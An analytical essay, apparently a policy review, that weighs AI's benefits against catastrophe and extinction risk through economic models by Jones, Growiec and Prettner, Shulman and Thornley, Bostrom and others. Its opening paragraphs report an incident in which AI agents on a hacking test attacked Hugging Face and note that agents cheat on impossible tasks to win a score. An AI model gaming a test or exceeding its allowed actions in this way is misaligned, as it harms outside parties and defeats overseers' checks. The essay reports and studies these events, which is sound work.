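Some people conclude that the test was badly designed. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that ExploitGym told agents to hack and that 30–40% of its target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. Impossible tasks are well known to make AI agents cheat. On this reading, the agents were pursuing a good score, and better tests and stronger isolation would prevent most such behaviour.

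Others are alarmed that a test score was enough motive. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, another investigator calls the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. Amodei thinks the damage was small because the agents' abilities were limited. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), which is one reason he wants to slow capability gains.

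These people mostly accept the same facts but disagree about what the facts imply for more capable models. Suppose a regulator had put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. If such an incident is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, the estimate should rise to about 14%. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, because careless testing would often produce it in a safe world too, the estimate should rise to about 6%. The investigation does not establish how much more likely the incident is in a world heading for catastrophe.

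The investigation also had limits that make its findings hard to generalise. The investigators could not query the internal OpenAI model behind most of the activity, and they relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. Some LessWrong commenters doubt the investigation's independence because OpenAI could redact the report. METR says that it took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and that it disclosed in the report any redactions important to the conclusions.

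### Whether the probabilities are usable

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a 2024 essay why they advise policymakers not to act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory, as physicists sometimes can, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and they see no reason why a government should impose burdens on people because of some experts' guesses.

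They also argue that nobody can measure forecasting skill for very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a chance of 1 in 10,000, and the true chance of each is 1 in 100. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, in which case the forecaster looks excellent despite being wrong by a factor of 100.

The usual reply is that people who ignore the probability still implicitly assume one. AI Impacts points out that policy decisions are always implicit bets on guesses about the future. In the board's example, the break-even chance of an attack was 1 in 500. Even if directors who want to save as many lives as possible refuse to estimate the chance, they act as if it is lower than that when they release the model and higher when they hold it back.

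This reply is correct about decisions that compare expected harms and benefits. It shows that the board needs some view of whether the risk is above or below 1 in 500, but it doesn't make the survey figures reliable. Some measures, such as better security, may be worth their cost over such a wide range of probabilities that an exact figure hardly matters. Some decision rules, such as maximin (choosing the option with the least bad worst case), don't use probabilities at all.

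Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with AI Impacts less than it seems. AI Impacts treats its results as rough estimates that need more careful analysis, and does not recommend acting on the exact numbers. It considers them useful mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody working in AI worries about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that and still object to a law that relied on the 5% figure.

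### Scenarios and insurance methods

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more structured way to make these estimates. They argue that the first difficulty is knowing what to estimate. Drug regulators mostly know what harms to look for, such as liver damage, but some of the worst harms from AI may be ones that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on past events will leave them out.

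Their method has three stages:

1. One team writes detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do.
3. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again with new or improved scenarios.

American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The description gave the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so insurers could work out which buildings and workers the bomb would affect.

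The mathematics comes from insurance. If *N* catastrophes happen in a period and *Z*ᵢ is the loss from each one, the total loss is *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N. Both the number of catastrophes and the size of each loss are uncertain, so the total is a range of possible losses, each with its own probability. In the simplest version, the average total loss is the expected number of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss from each. A scenario with a 1 in 200 chance each year and an average loss of $40 billion adds $200 million to the expected yearly loss. A government would also want to know the chance of a loss far above the average.

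The board could use a similar approach for biological weapons. Suppose its analysts expect ten serious attempts to misuse the model in a year. They think the filters would fail in 20% of these attempts, and that an attacker who got past them would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a weapon that kills millions. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 500. If engineers cut the failure rate of the filters to 2%, the risk falls to about 1 in 5,000.

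These inputs are also guesses, but outside testers can at least measure how often the filters fail, which they can't do for "the chance of catastrophe". Writing a detailed scenario also means explaining every step, which can expose an implausible one. But a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove the uncertainty. The method would also work less well for extinction, because underwriters have no comparable loss to use.

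### The evidence dilemma

Better evidence takes time to collect, and AI keeps changing in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. If policymakers act early, they may impose ineffective or harmful rules, which can be hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected against a serious danger.

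The dilemma is less severe when small failures come before large ones. The attack on Hugging Face gave regulators evidence about how groups of agents behave and did little harm to anyone outside the companies involved. Regulators can't count on such warnings for every risk. An epidemic could be the first clear evidence that a model's filters were too weak to prevent help with a biological weapon.

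## Weighing benefits against extinction risk in one calculation

Faster growth and a chance of extinction are hard to compare because one is measured in dollars and the other in lives. Economists put both on one scale by asking how much money people would give up to lower their risk of death. The result depends on a few assumptions, and reasonable choices can lead to accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction or rejecting a one-in-fifty chance.

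### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million and avoid one death on average, so the value is $10 million, though this doesn't mean anyone would agree to die for that amount.

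In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley explain how governments get a figure for the value of a statistical life. Researchers either ask people how much they would pay to lower their risk of death or look at their choices, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

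In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones converts the value of a life into a value for each remaining year. If the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. That is about six times average annual consumption in the United States, which is about $40,000 per person.

### Growth against a yearly risk of extinction

Jones imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* for each year people run it, and that carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone in each of those years. Society chooses how long to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at the start, and the survivors stay at the higher level of consumption forever. They should keep the AI running as long as:

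*δ* × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for people who consume *c*. The left side is the expected loss from one more year of risk, and the right side is the gain from one more year of growth.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A year of life is now worth six years of consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption each year. This is less than the 10% gain, so it is worth continuing to develop AI. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the loss from the risk then equals the gain from growth.

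How soon that happens depends on utility, the benefit people get from what they consume. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. If today's consumption is 1, the value of a year of life at consumption *c* is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when *c* is about 55. Consumption reaches that level after 40 years of 10% growth. The chance of surviving 40 years at 1% risk per year is *e*^(−0.4), or 67%.

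| Years of running the AI | Consumption (today = 1) | Chance of survival | Value of a year of life for survivors | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 6 | 6.00 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 82% | 8 | 6.55 |
| 40 | 55 | 67% | 10 | 6.70 |
| 60 | 403 | 55% | 12 | 6.59 |
| 80 | 2,981 | 45% | 14 | 6.29 |

The best choice is therefore to accept a 33% chance of extinction, even though doing so raises expected value by only 12%.

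Jones made up the 1% yearly risk to illustrate the rule, and he also tries 2%. At 2%, the risk from the first year of AI is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while AI adds only 10%, so people should never switch it on. The best length of AI use falls from 40 years at a yearly risk of 1% to about 7 years at 1.5%, and to none above about 1.7%. Expert estimates of the risk differ by far more than these values do, so a legislator could not use this version of the calculation to decide.

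### Faster diminishing returns to consumption

Most people would probably find a second car less useful than the first, and a tenth car almost useless. Economists use a parameter, γ (gamma), to describe how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls. Logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1. If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much benefit as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

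With γ at 2 or 3, the total benefit is limited. If a year of life today is worth 6, infinite consumption would raise its value only to 7 when γ is 2, and to 6.5 when γ is 3. Extinction would take away all 6, so great wealth can't compensate for much risk of it.

| γ | Highest possible value of a year of life (today = 6) | Best length of AI use | Rise in consumption | Risk of extinction accepted |
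|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

These figures again use 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk. Jones finds logarithmic utility unappealing for this purpose because it would justify any extinction risk short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption. He notes that much of the economics literature uses risk-aversion values above 1.

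For a single small decision, γ hardly matters. Suppose that releasing the board's model would permanently raise everyone's consumption by 0.1%. With a year of life worth six years of consumption, the release is worthwhile if it adds less than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of extinction. But γ matters more as consumption grows. If γ is 2 and consumption has doubled, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption, and another 0.1% gain justifies a risk of only 1 in 13,000. A board that kept using the 1 in 6,000 limit would take too much risk as people became richer.

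The limit also depends on whose consumption the board uses. Jones points out that poorer people gain more from growth and would accept more risk. If γ is 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth only 2.5 years of that person's consumption. This person would run an AI with a 2% yearly extinction risk, while the average American would refuse. Since both would face the same risk, no single level suits everyone.

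### Longer lives

AI might also help people live longer, which Jones accounts for in a second model. In this model, people choose once between adopting AI forever and never adopting it. Adopting it carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate may fall by half. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which adopting AI is still worthwhile.

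| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and Jones says they are in the same units as extinction risk. If AI halves the death rate but brings no extra growth, his formula still gives an acceptable risk of about 26%.

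The strongest economic case for accepting risk therefore comes from medicine, which Amodei also emphasises. A life expectancy of 200 years exceeds his forecast of 150. At 150 years, the acceptable risk in Jones's model is about 21% with γ at 2 and growth of 10%. But to justify that much risk, a company's AI would have to cut deaths from nearly every cause, not just speed up the search for some treatments.

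### Limits of the comparison

Both of Jones's models leave out choices that people have. In the first, consumption stops growing when people switch off the AI. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds 2% growth without AI and lets the risk arrive over time. People then have less reason to accept the risk, because they will get richer anyway. With almost logarithmic utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk of extinction from about 31% to 14%.

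The second model leaves out the possibility of waiting. Suppose the risk today is 20%, γ is 2 and AI would double life expectancy. Adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, since 20% is below the limit of 29%. But if a few years of safety work would reduce the risk to 5%, waiting could be much better than either option. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay AI until nobody can lower the risk any further.

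Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces a 10% risk of dying in either case, but losing 10% of the population would leave 90% alive to rebuild and have children, while extinction would leave nobody. Jones notes that many people think the two should not count equally, and that agreeing with them could lower the acceptable risk.

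The model distinguishes extinction from purely economic disasters, which are easier to recover from. If γ is 2, permanently halving everyone's consumption lowers the value of a year of life from 6 to 5, while extinction lowers it to 0. A society that followed the calculation would permanently give up half its consumption to avoid any risk of extinction above about 17%.

### How much to spend on prevention

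Even if AI is coming anyway, governments still have to decide how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts with the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000 a year. Spread over 10 to 20 years, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year.

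He compares this with COVID-19, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, but the comparison makes a large sacrifice for a 1% risk seem less strange.

Being willing to pay $100,000 to remove a risk doesn't make it sensible to spend $100,000 on measures that barely reduce it. Jones therefore adds the effectiveness of the spending to his model. In his central case:

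- The risk of extinction is 1%, and it arrives once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of it.
- A full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, which lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best level of spending in this case is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2%, along with the value of life, the time available and the effectiveness of spending. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the simulations. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%.

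The best amount to spend is zero in runs where even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar's worth of expected deaths. This happens when the risk is very small, when money does little to reduce it, or both. The average is below the central case because ineffective measures can reduce the best amount to zero, while very effective ones don't raise it in proportion. When measures are very effective, a modest sum removes most of the risk.

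These percentages appear too high given Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The discrepancy seems to come from a unit mismatch in the January 2025 draft. The formula measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as only one, which understates the cost tenfold.

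With matching units, the central case justifies no spending, because the first dollar returns only about 40 cents. Spending becomes worthwhile at higher risks. At a 5% risk, the median in the survey of AI researchers, the corrected formula gives spending of about 8% of GDP a year with the other assumptions unchanged. That figure is on the high side, because the survey's 5% covers a much longer period than ten years. The abstract of Jones's published chapter makes the weaker claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of his scenarios.

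### Calculations that reject the technology

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach far more cautious conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They study AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and that takes over the main economic decisions. In their central case, this AI raises annual consumption growth from 1.75% to 30%, but it may have the wrong goals and kill everyone immediately. They discount future welfare at 3% a year.

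| γ | Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | About 430 |
| 2 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 47,000 |

Growiec and Prettner consider γ = 2 realistic and conclude that a society with this value should not build such AI unless it is almost completely safe. In a scenario where the danger keeps growing as consumption rises and nobody acts to reduce it, they find no case in which building the AI is worthwhile at γ = 2.

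The last column of the table explains much of the difference from Jones. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has no value when a person consumes one unit, which they treat as the minimum for survival. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 units. At γ = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or about $1.9 billion for an average American. When people choose jobs or buy smoke alarms, they don't act as if a year of life were worth anywhere near that much.

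If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, the same growth and discount rates give an acceptable risk of about 8% at γ = 2. Anyone who believes the higher expert estimates of the danger would still consider the risk too high. But the extreme figure of 1 in 100,000 comes from the assumed value of life, so a regulator should not adopt it as a safety limit.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even under logarithmic utility, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less drastic than it looks, because at 30% growth consumption would return to its original level in about seven years. The same people would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were never to have the AI, so their willingness to take that risk is not an argument against paying for safety.

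The people making these decisions may be less cautious than the public. Growiec and Prettner suggest that leaders of AI companies are probably less risk-averse than average, given how they succeeded in business, and that competition may push them to gamble regardless of their own attitude to risk. If so, a board could follow its own values and still make a choice that most people exposed to the danger would consider wrong.

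### Prevention without appeal to future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending on extinction risk with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, using the value of a statistical life that agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. On their view, governments don't need the common argument that an enormous number of people might live in the future.

They consider a ten-year package of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. It includes better protective equipment, early detection of new diseases and research on AI safety. The calculation goes as follows:

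1. The package costs at most $400 billion.
2. It lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
4. Across 330 million Americans, the package saves about 181,500 lives on average.
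5. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
6. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost, and about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The package is worth more than 20 times its cost with the official central value of life, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

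Step 2 is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many versions of the present world and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They don't derive this figure from evidence. The package breaks even at about 1 in 1,600, so their cautious version fails if the estimate is too optimistic by a factor of two. Their assumption also makes each dollar about 20 times as effective as in Jones's central case, so they can support spending on risks that would not justify it under his corrected formula.

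Most of the money would go to defence against pandemics. Work on AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, which would pay for itself on the same cautious assumptions if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A supporter of the benefits-first view could easily accept this spending, since it doesn't require anyone to delay a model. The calculation does not show that holding back a useful model would be worthwhile by the same standard, because the deaths of patients in the meantime would have to be counted against the delay.

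### Future generations and discounting

Shulman and Thornley avoid basing their argument on future generations, partly because doing so could justify extreme policies. If the loss of all future people outweighed everything else, a government should accept almost any sacrifice by the living for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies that could rebuild civilisation, or hold back useful technologies that pose only very small risks. Voters would reject such policies, and Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much.

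Even a small concern for future people can change the results. In his work on spending, Jones also counts a future population the same size as today's and values each life at twice the remaining life of an average American now. This raises average spending in his simulations from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP and halves the share of runs with no spending. The correction for units would lower these amounts too, but counting future people would still make prevention more valuable.

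At a discount rate of 3% a year, welfare a century from now has about 5% of its present weight. This discounting leads to a disturbing result in Growiec and Prettner's calculations. With logarithmic utility and growth of 30%, people should build an AI that is certain to kill everyone, provided that it does so at least 42 years later. At a discount rate of 0.2%, they should refuse unless extinction is at least 267 years away.

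Jones shows that caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on how AI affects lifespans. When AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, and γ is 2, reducing the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. When AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

This second result depends on the unusual assumption that the birth rate stays the same while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. Jones subtracts population growth from the discount rate, which leaves 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. That difference makes the future with AI about 11 times as valuable, even before any gain in consumption. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans doubles the population only once, and the acceptable risk is at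 most 50%. That is still very high, and someone who thinks that adding people has no value in itself would have to calculate the acceptable risk differently.

### The assumptions that decide the result

| Assumption | Benefits tend to win if | Risk tends to win if |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Great wealth keeps adding a lot to people's lives | People gain little from wealth far above today's |
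| Longer lives | AI greatly lowers death rates, and nothing else could | AI mainly raises incomes |
| Discounting | Extinction would come late and distant welfare counts for little | Distant welfare counts, and AI doesn't lengthen lives |
| Future people | They don't count, or AI would make many more of them | They count, and AI mainly threatens their existence |
| Safety spending | Nobody can lower the risk much, and it is already small | Money or time could make AI much safer before people adopt it |

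Andreessen expects AI to produce an economic boom, but in these models a boom counts for little against extinction unless utility is close to logarithmic. Supporters of the benefits-first view have a better argument if they emphasise longer lives. They would then have to explain why people need to accept the risk now, since everyone who survived a delay could still get the same medical benefits.

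Supporters of precommitment can't get a universal risk limit from these calculations either. Acceptable risks range from 1 in 100,000 to more than 90%, mostly because the calculations use different values and assumptions that no laboratory test can settle. The effectiveness of safety work is easier to investigate. If a company can show that six months of work would halve its model's chance of causing a catastrophe, the board can weigh that reduction against the drawbacks of the delay without first agreeing on the value of infinite wealth.

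## Deciding whether to wait

Most of the calculations above compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. A board or a government can also wait. During the wait, safety research may lower the risk, but people will keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out how to balance these effects, first with a very simple model and then with more realistic ones. He counts only the interests of people alive today.

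### A choice between now and never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy as long as:

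(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The break-even risk is about 97%, but it depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. If people lived to 150, as Amodei imagines, a 30-year-old would have 120 years left, and the break-even risk would be 67%.

### Waiting while safety improves

In the next model, safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year, but each person also has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in that year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as:

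*k* × *P* > *m*₀ × (1 − *P*) − *m*₁

*P* is the probability that a launch now would kill everyone, and *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ (1/40) before the launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. The left side is the risk that a year of waiting removes. The right side is the chance of dying in that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small amount for the year of life people get while they wait.

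If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105. A year of waiting then removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk and loses the equivalent of about 1.9 points, so waiting is barely worthwhile. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and it equals the loss after eight months, when the risk reaches 18.6%. The table applies the same rule to other cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 95% |
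|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31 years corrects a misprint in Bostrom's table that a reader noticed. The justified wait is short when safety work is fast, because little risk remains after a year or two, and also when it is slow, because waiting achieves little. For example, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies no wait.

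The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. A yearly death rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths among the world's 8 billion people, more than three times the 62 million that Bostrom's own daily figure implies. In the model, everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whereas most real deaths come in old age. With a death rate of 0.8%, close to the real one, people facing a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait roughly ten years instead of eight months.

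### Discounting, quality of life and very long lives

Bostrom then gives future years less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the centuries people might gain lose most of their value, but the danger of dying soon counts almost as much as before, so the best launch date moves later.

If life would be better after the launch, the best launch date also moves earlier, because each year of waiting is a year without the improvement. But once the future looks attractive enough, making it 1,000 times better changes the date little, since people mainly want to survive until it arrives.

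The last change assumes that extra years have diminishing value, so ten more years mean more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. The table adds these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions | Risk of 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk of 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk of 50%, falling 1% a year |
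|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| Discounting at 3% added | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch added | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| Diminishing value of extra years added | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Even with all the assumptions in place, people would launch at a high risk. In the middle column, the risk is still about 21% after the 8.4-year wait.

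### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old or very ill may not survive a delay of five years, and someone whose life is hard has less to lose. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off favors an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but he argues that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

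Bostrom considers one view that would reverse this conclusion. On this view, a life is more or less complete at about 70, so the old have already had their share, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and longer waits are better. He rejects it, partly because of a study of hospital patients over 80. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life to spend the rest in excellent health.

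The argument from priority works only if the worst-off people get the treatments. One reader of the paper suggested that life extension might reach only 3,000 billionaires, in which case average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the dangerous system exists but before its developers deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 5% during the five years before the system exists, 70% for about four months afterward, 25% for the following year, and more slowly after that.

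With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for about nine months once the system exists, then launch at a risk of about 9%. If people could skip the first five years, they would do better in the model by skipping them and then pausing for 16 months. They would launch four and a half years sooner, at a risk of about 10%. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people move quickly towards the capability and then slow down before full deployment.

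He also warns that a badly timed pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively afterwards.

Another version of the model adds safety tests. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15% to 12%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results allow an earlier launch. The best plan in this version makes the launch depend on the test results, as an if-then commitment does. So someone who accepts Bostrom's case for speed could still want a rule fixed in advance, if the developer would actually follow it.

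In all these models, the danger from AI comes at launch, so hurrying to build the system adds no risk of its own. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) instead allows for a catastrophe at any time during development, through both step risk and state risk. The model covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. It assumes a 75% chance of losing control if nobody slows down, based on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

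In Gan's main case, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power spent on safety research, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Starting the pause later never lowers the risk further. A pause that begins from about month 17 onward raises the risk even if it is devoted to safety research, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

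A later pause is clearly better than an earlier one only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings lose much of their value. If productivity triples and half of the early findings become useless, the best time to start the pause is month 9, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at the start. These results depend on assumed numbers, but Bostrom's strategy also assumes that developers can reach the harbour safely. Christiano's worry about theft during a delay applies here too.

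### Objections to Bostrom's models

Many of Bostrom's critics on LessWrong object that he counts only people alive today. One argues that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Another recalculated the waiting times for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The longer wait would lower their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk from about 19% to 6%.

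Bostrom replies that he doesn't consider this perspective correct on its own, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. A critic answers that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The 10% calculation supports the critic, because even a modest concern for future people lengthens the wait from months to a decade.

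Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk of catastrophe stand for the expected share of people who die. The simple model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, and the critic who raised the objection considers the first even worse because it would probably leave no survivors.

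Bostrom answers that he never meant the 97% figure as an acceptable risk. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. He also sees a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing technology to advance. The critic replies that the later models have the same problem at lower risks. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32%.

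People also care about more than their own lifespan. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out that they want their children to have happy lives, the world to continue, and their surroundings to make sense to them. Bostrom replies that love for children favours waiting, but love for ageing parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world better.

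Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom's calculations could help people decide whether to consent, but can't replace that decision. Bostrom says they don't support any particular policy.

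Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, which would reduce the number of deaths during a pause. In one version of Bostrom's model, death rates fall to the level of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as the system exists. This lengthens the best pause in one scenario with a 50% risk from 1.3 to 6.3 years. A critic complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is, although it could change his conclusion considerably.

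### Learning by waiting and learning by use

So far, waiting has helped because researchers make AI safer. It can also help people learn how dangerous AI already is, depending on where the information comes from.

Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of being safe. If it is safe, using it everywhere brings a benefit of 10 a year for ten years. If it is not, using it everywhere causes permanent damage of 200. The table shows the expected value of three plans. In the plans that begin with a year of waiting or limited use, people then use the system everywhere unless they have learnt that it is dangerous.

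| Plan | People learn the truth within a year, even without use | People learn it only from use | People learn it only from use, and any use can cause the full damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it everywhere now | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Wait a year | 81 | 61 | 61 |
| Use it in 5% of places for a year | 80 | 80 | 61 |

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a case in which society learns about a technology's dangers over time and cannot undo the damage. According to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), they found in 2024 that the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. Moving slowly lets society learn more about the dangers while it can still stop.

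Joshua Gans, another economist, found in 2025 that adoption should generally be faster when people learn from adoption. If hospitals can discover an AI system's errors only by using it, keeping it in the laboratory for another year delays both the benefits and the discovery of those errors. Under that assumption, waiting in the example above is worse than using the system everywhere at once, and a small trial is much better than either.

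A trial is useful only if its harm stays small. This is plausible for a tool that reads medical scans, because a faulty version in ten hospitals would harm only patients in those hospitals. It is much less plausible for a model that helps with biological weapons, since a single attacker with access could start an epidemic. A developer would need to learn about that kind of danger from tests that don't expose the public to it.

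Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*, noting that some side effects appear only after many people have used a technology for long enough. In their model, the best protection against a developer whose interests differ from society's is a cap on how fast the technology can expand, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

### When standing still is dangerous

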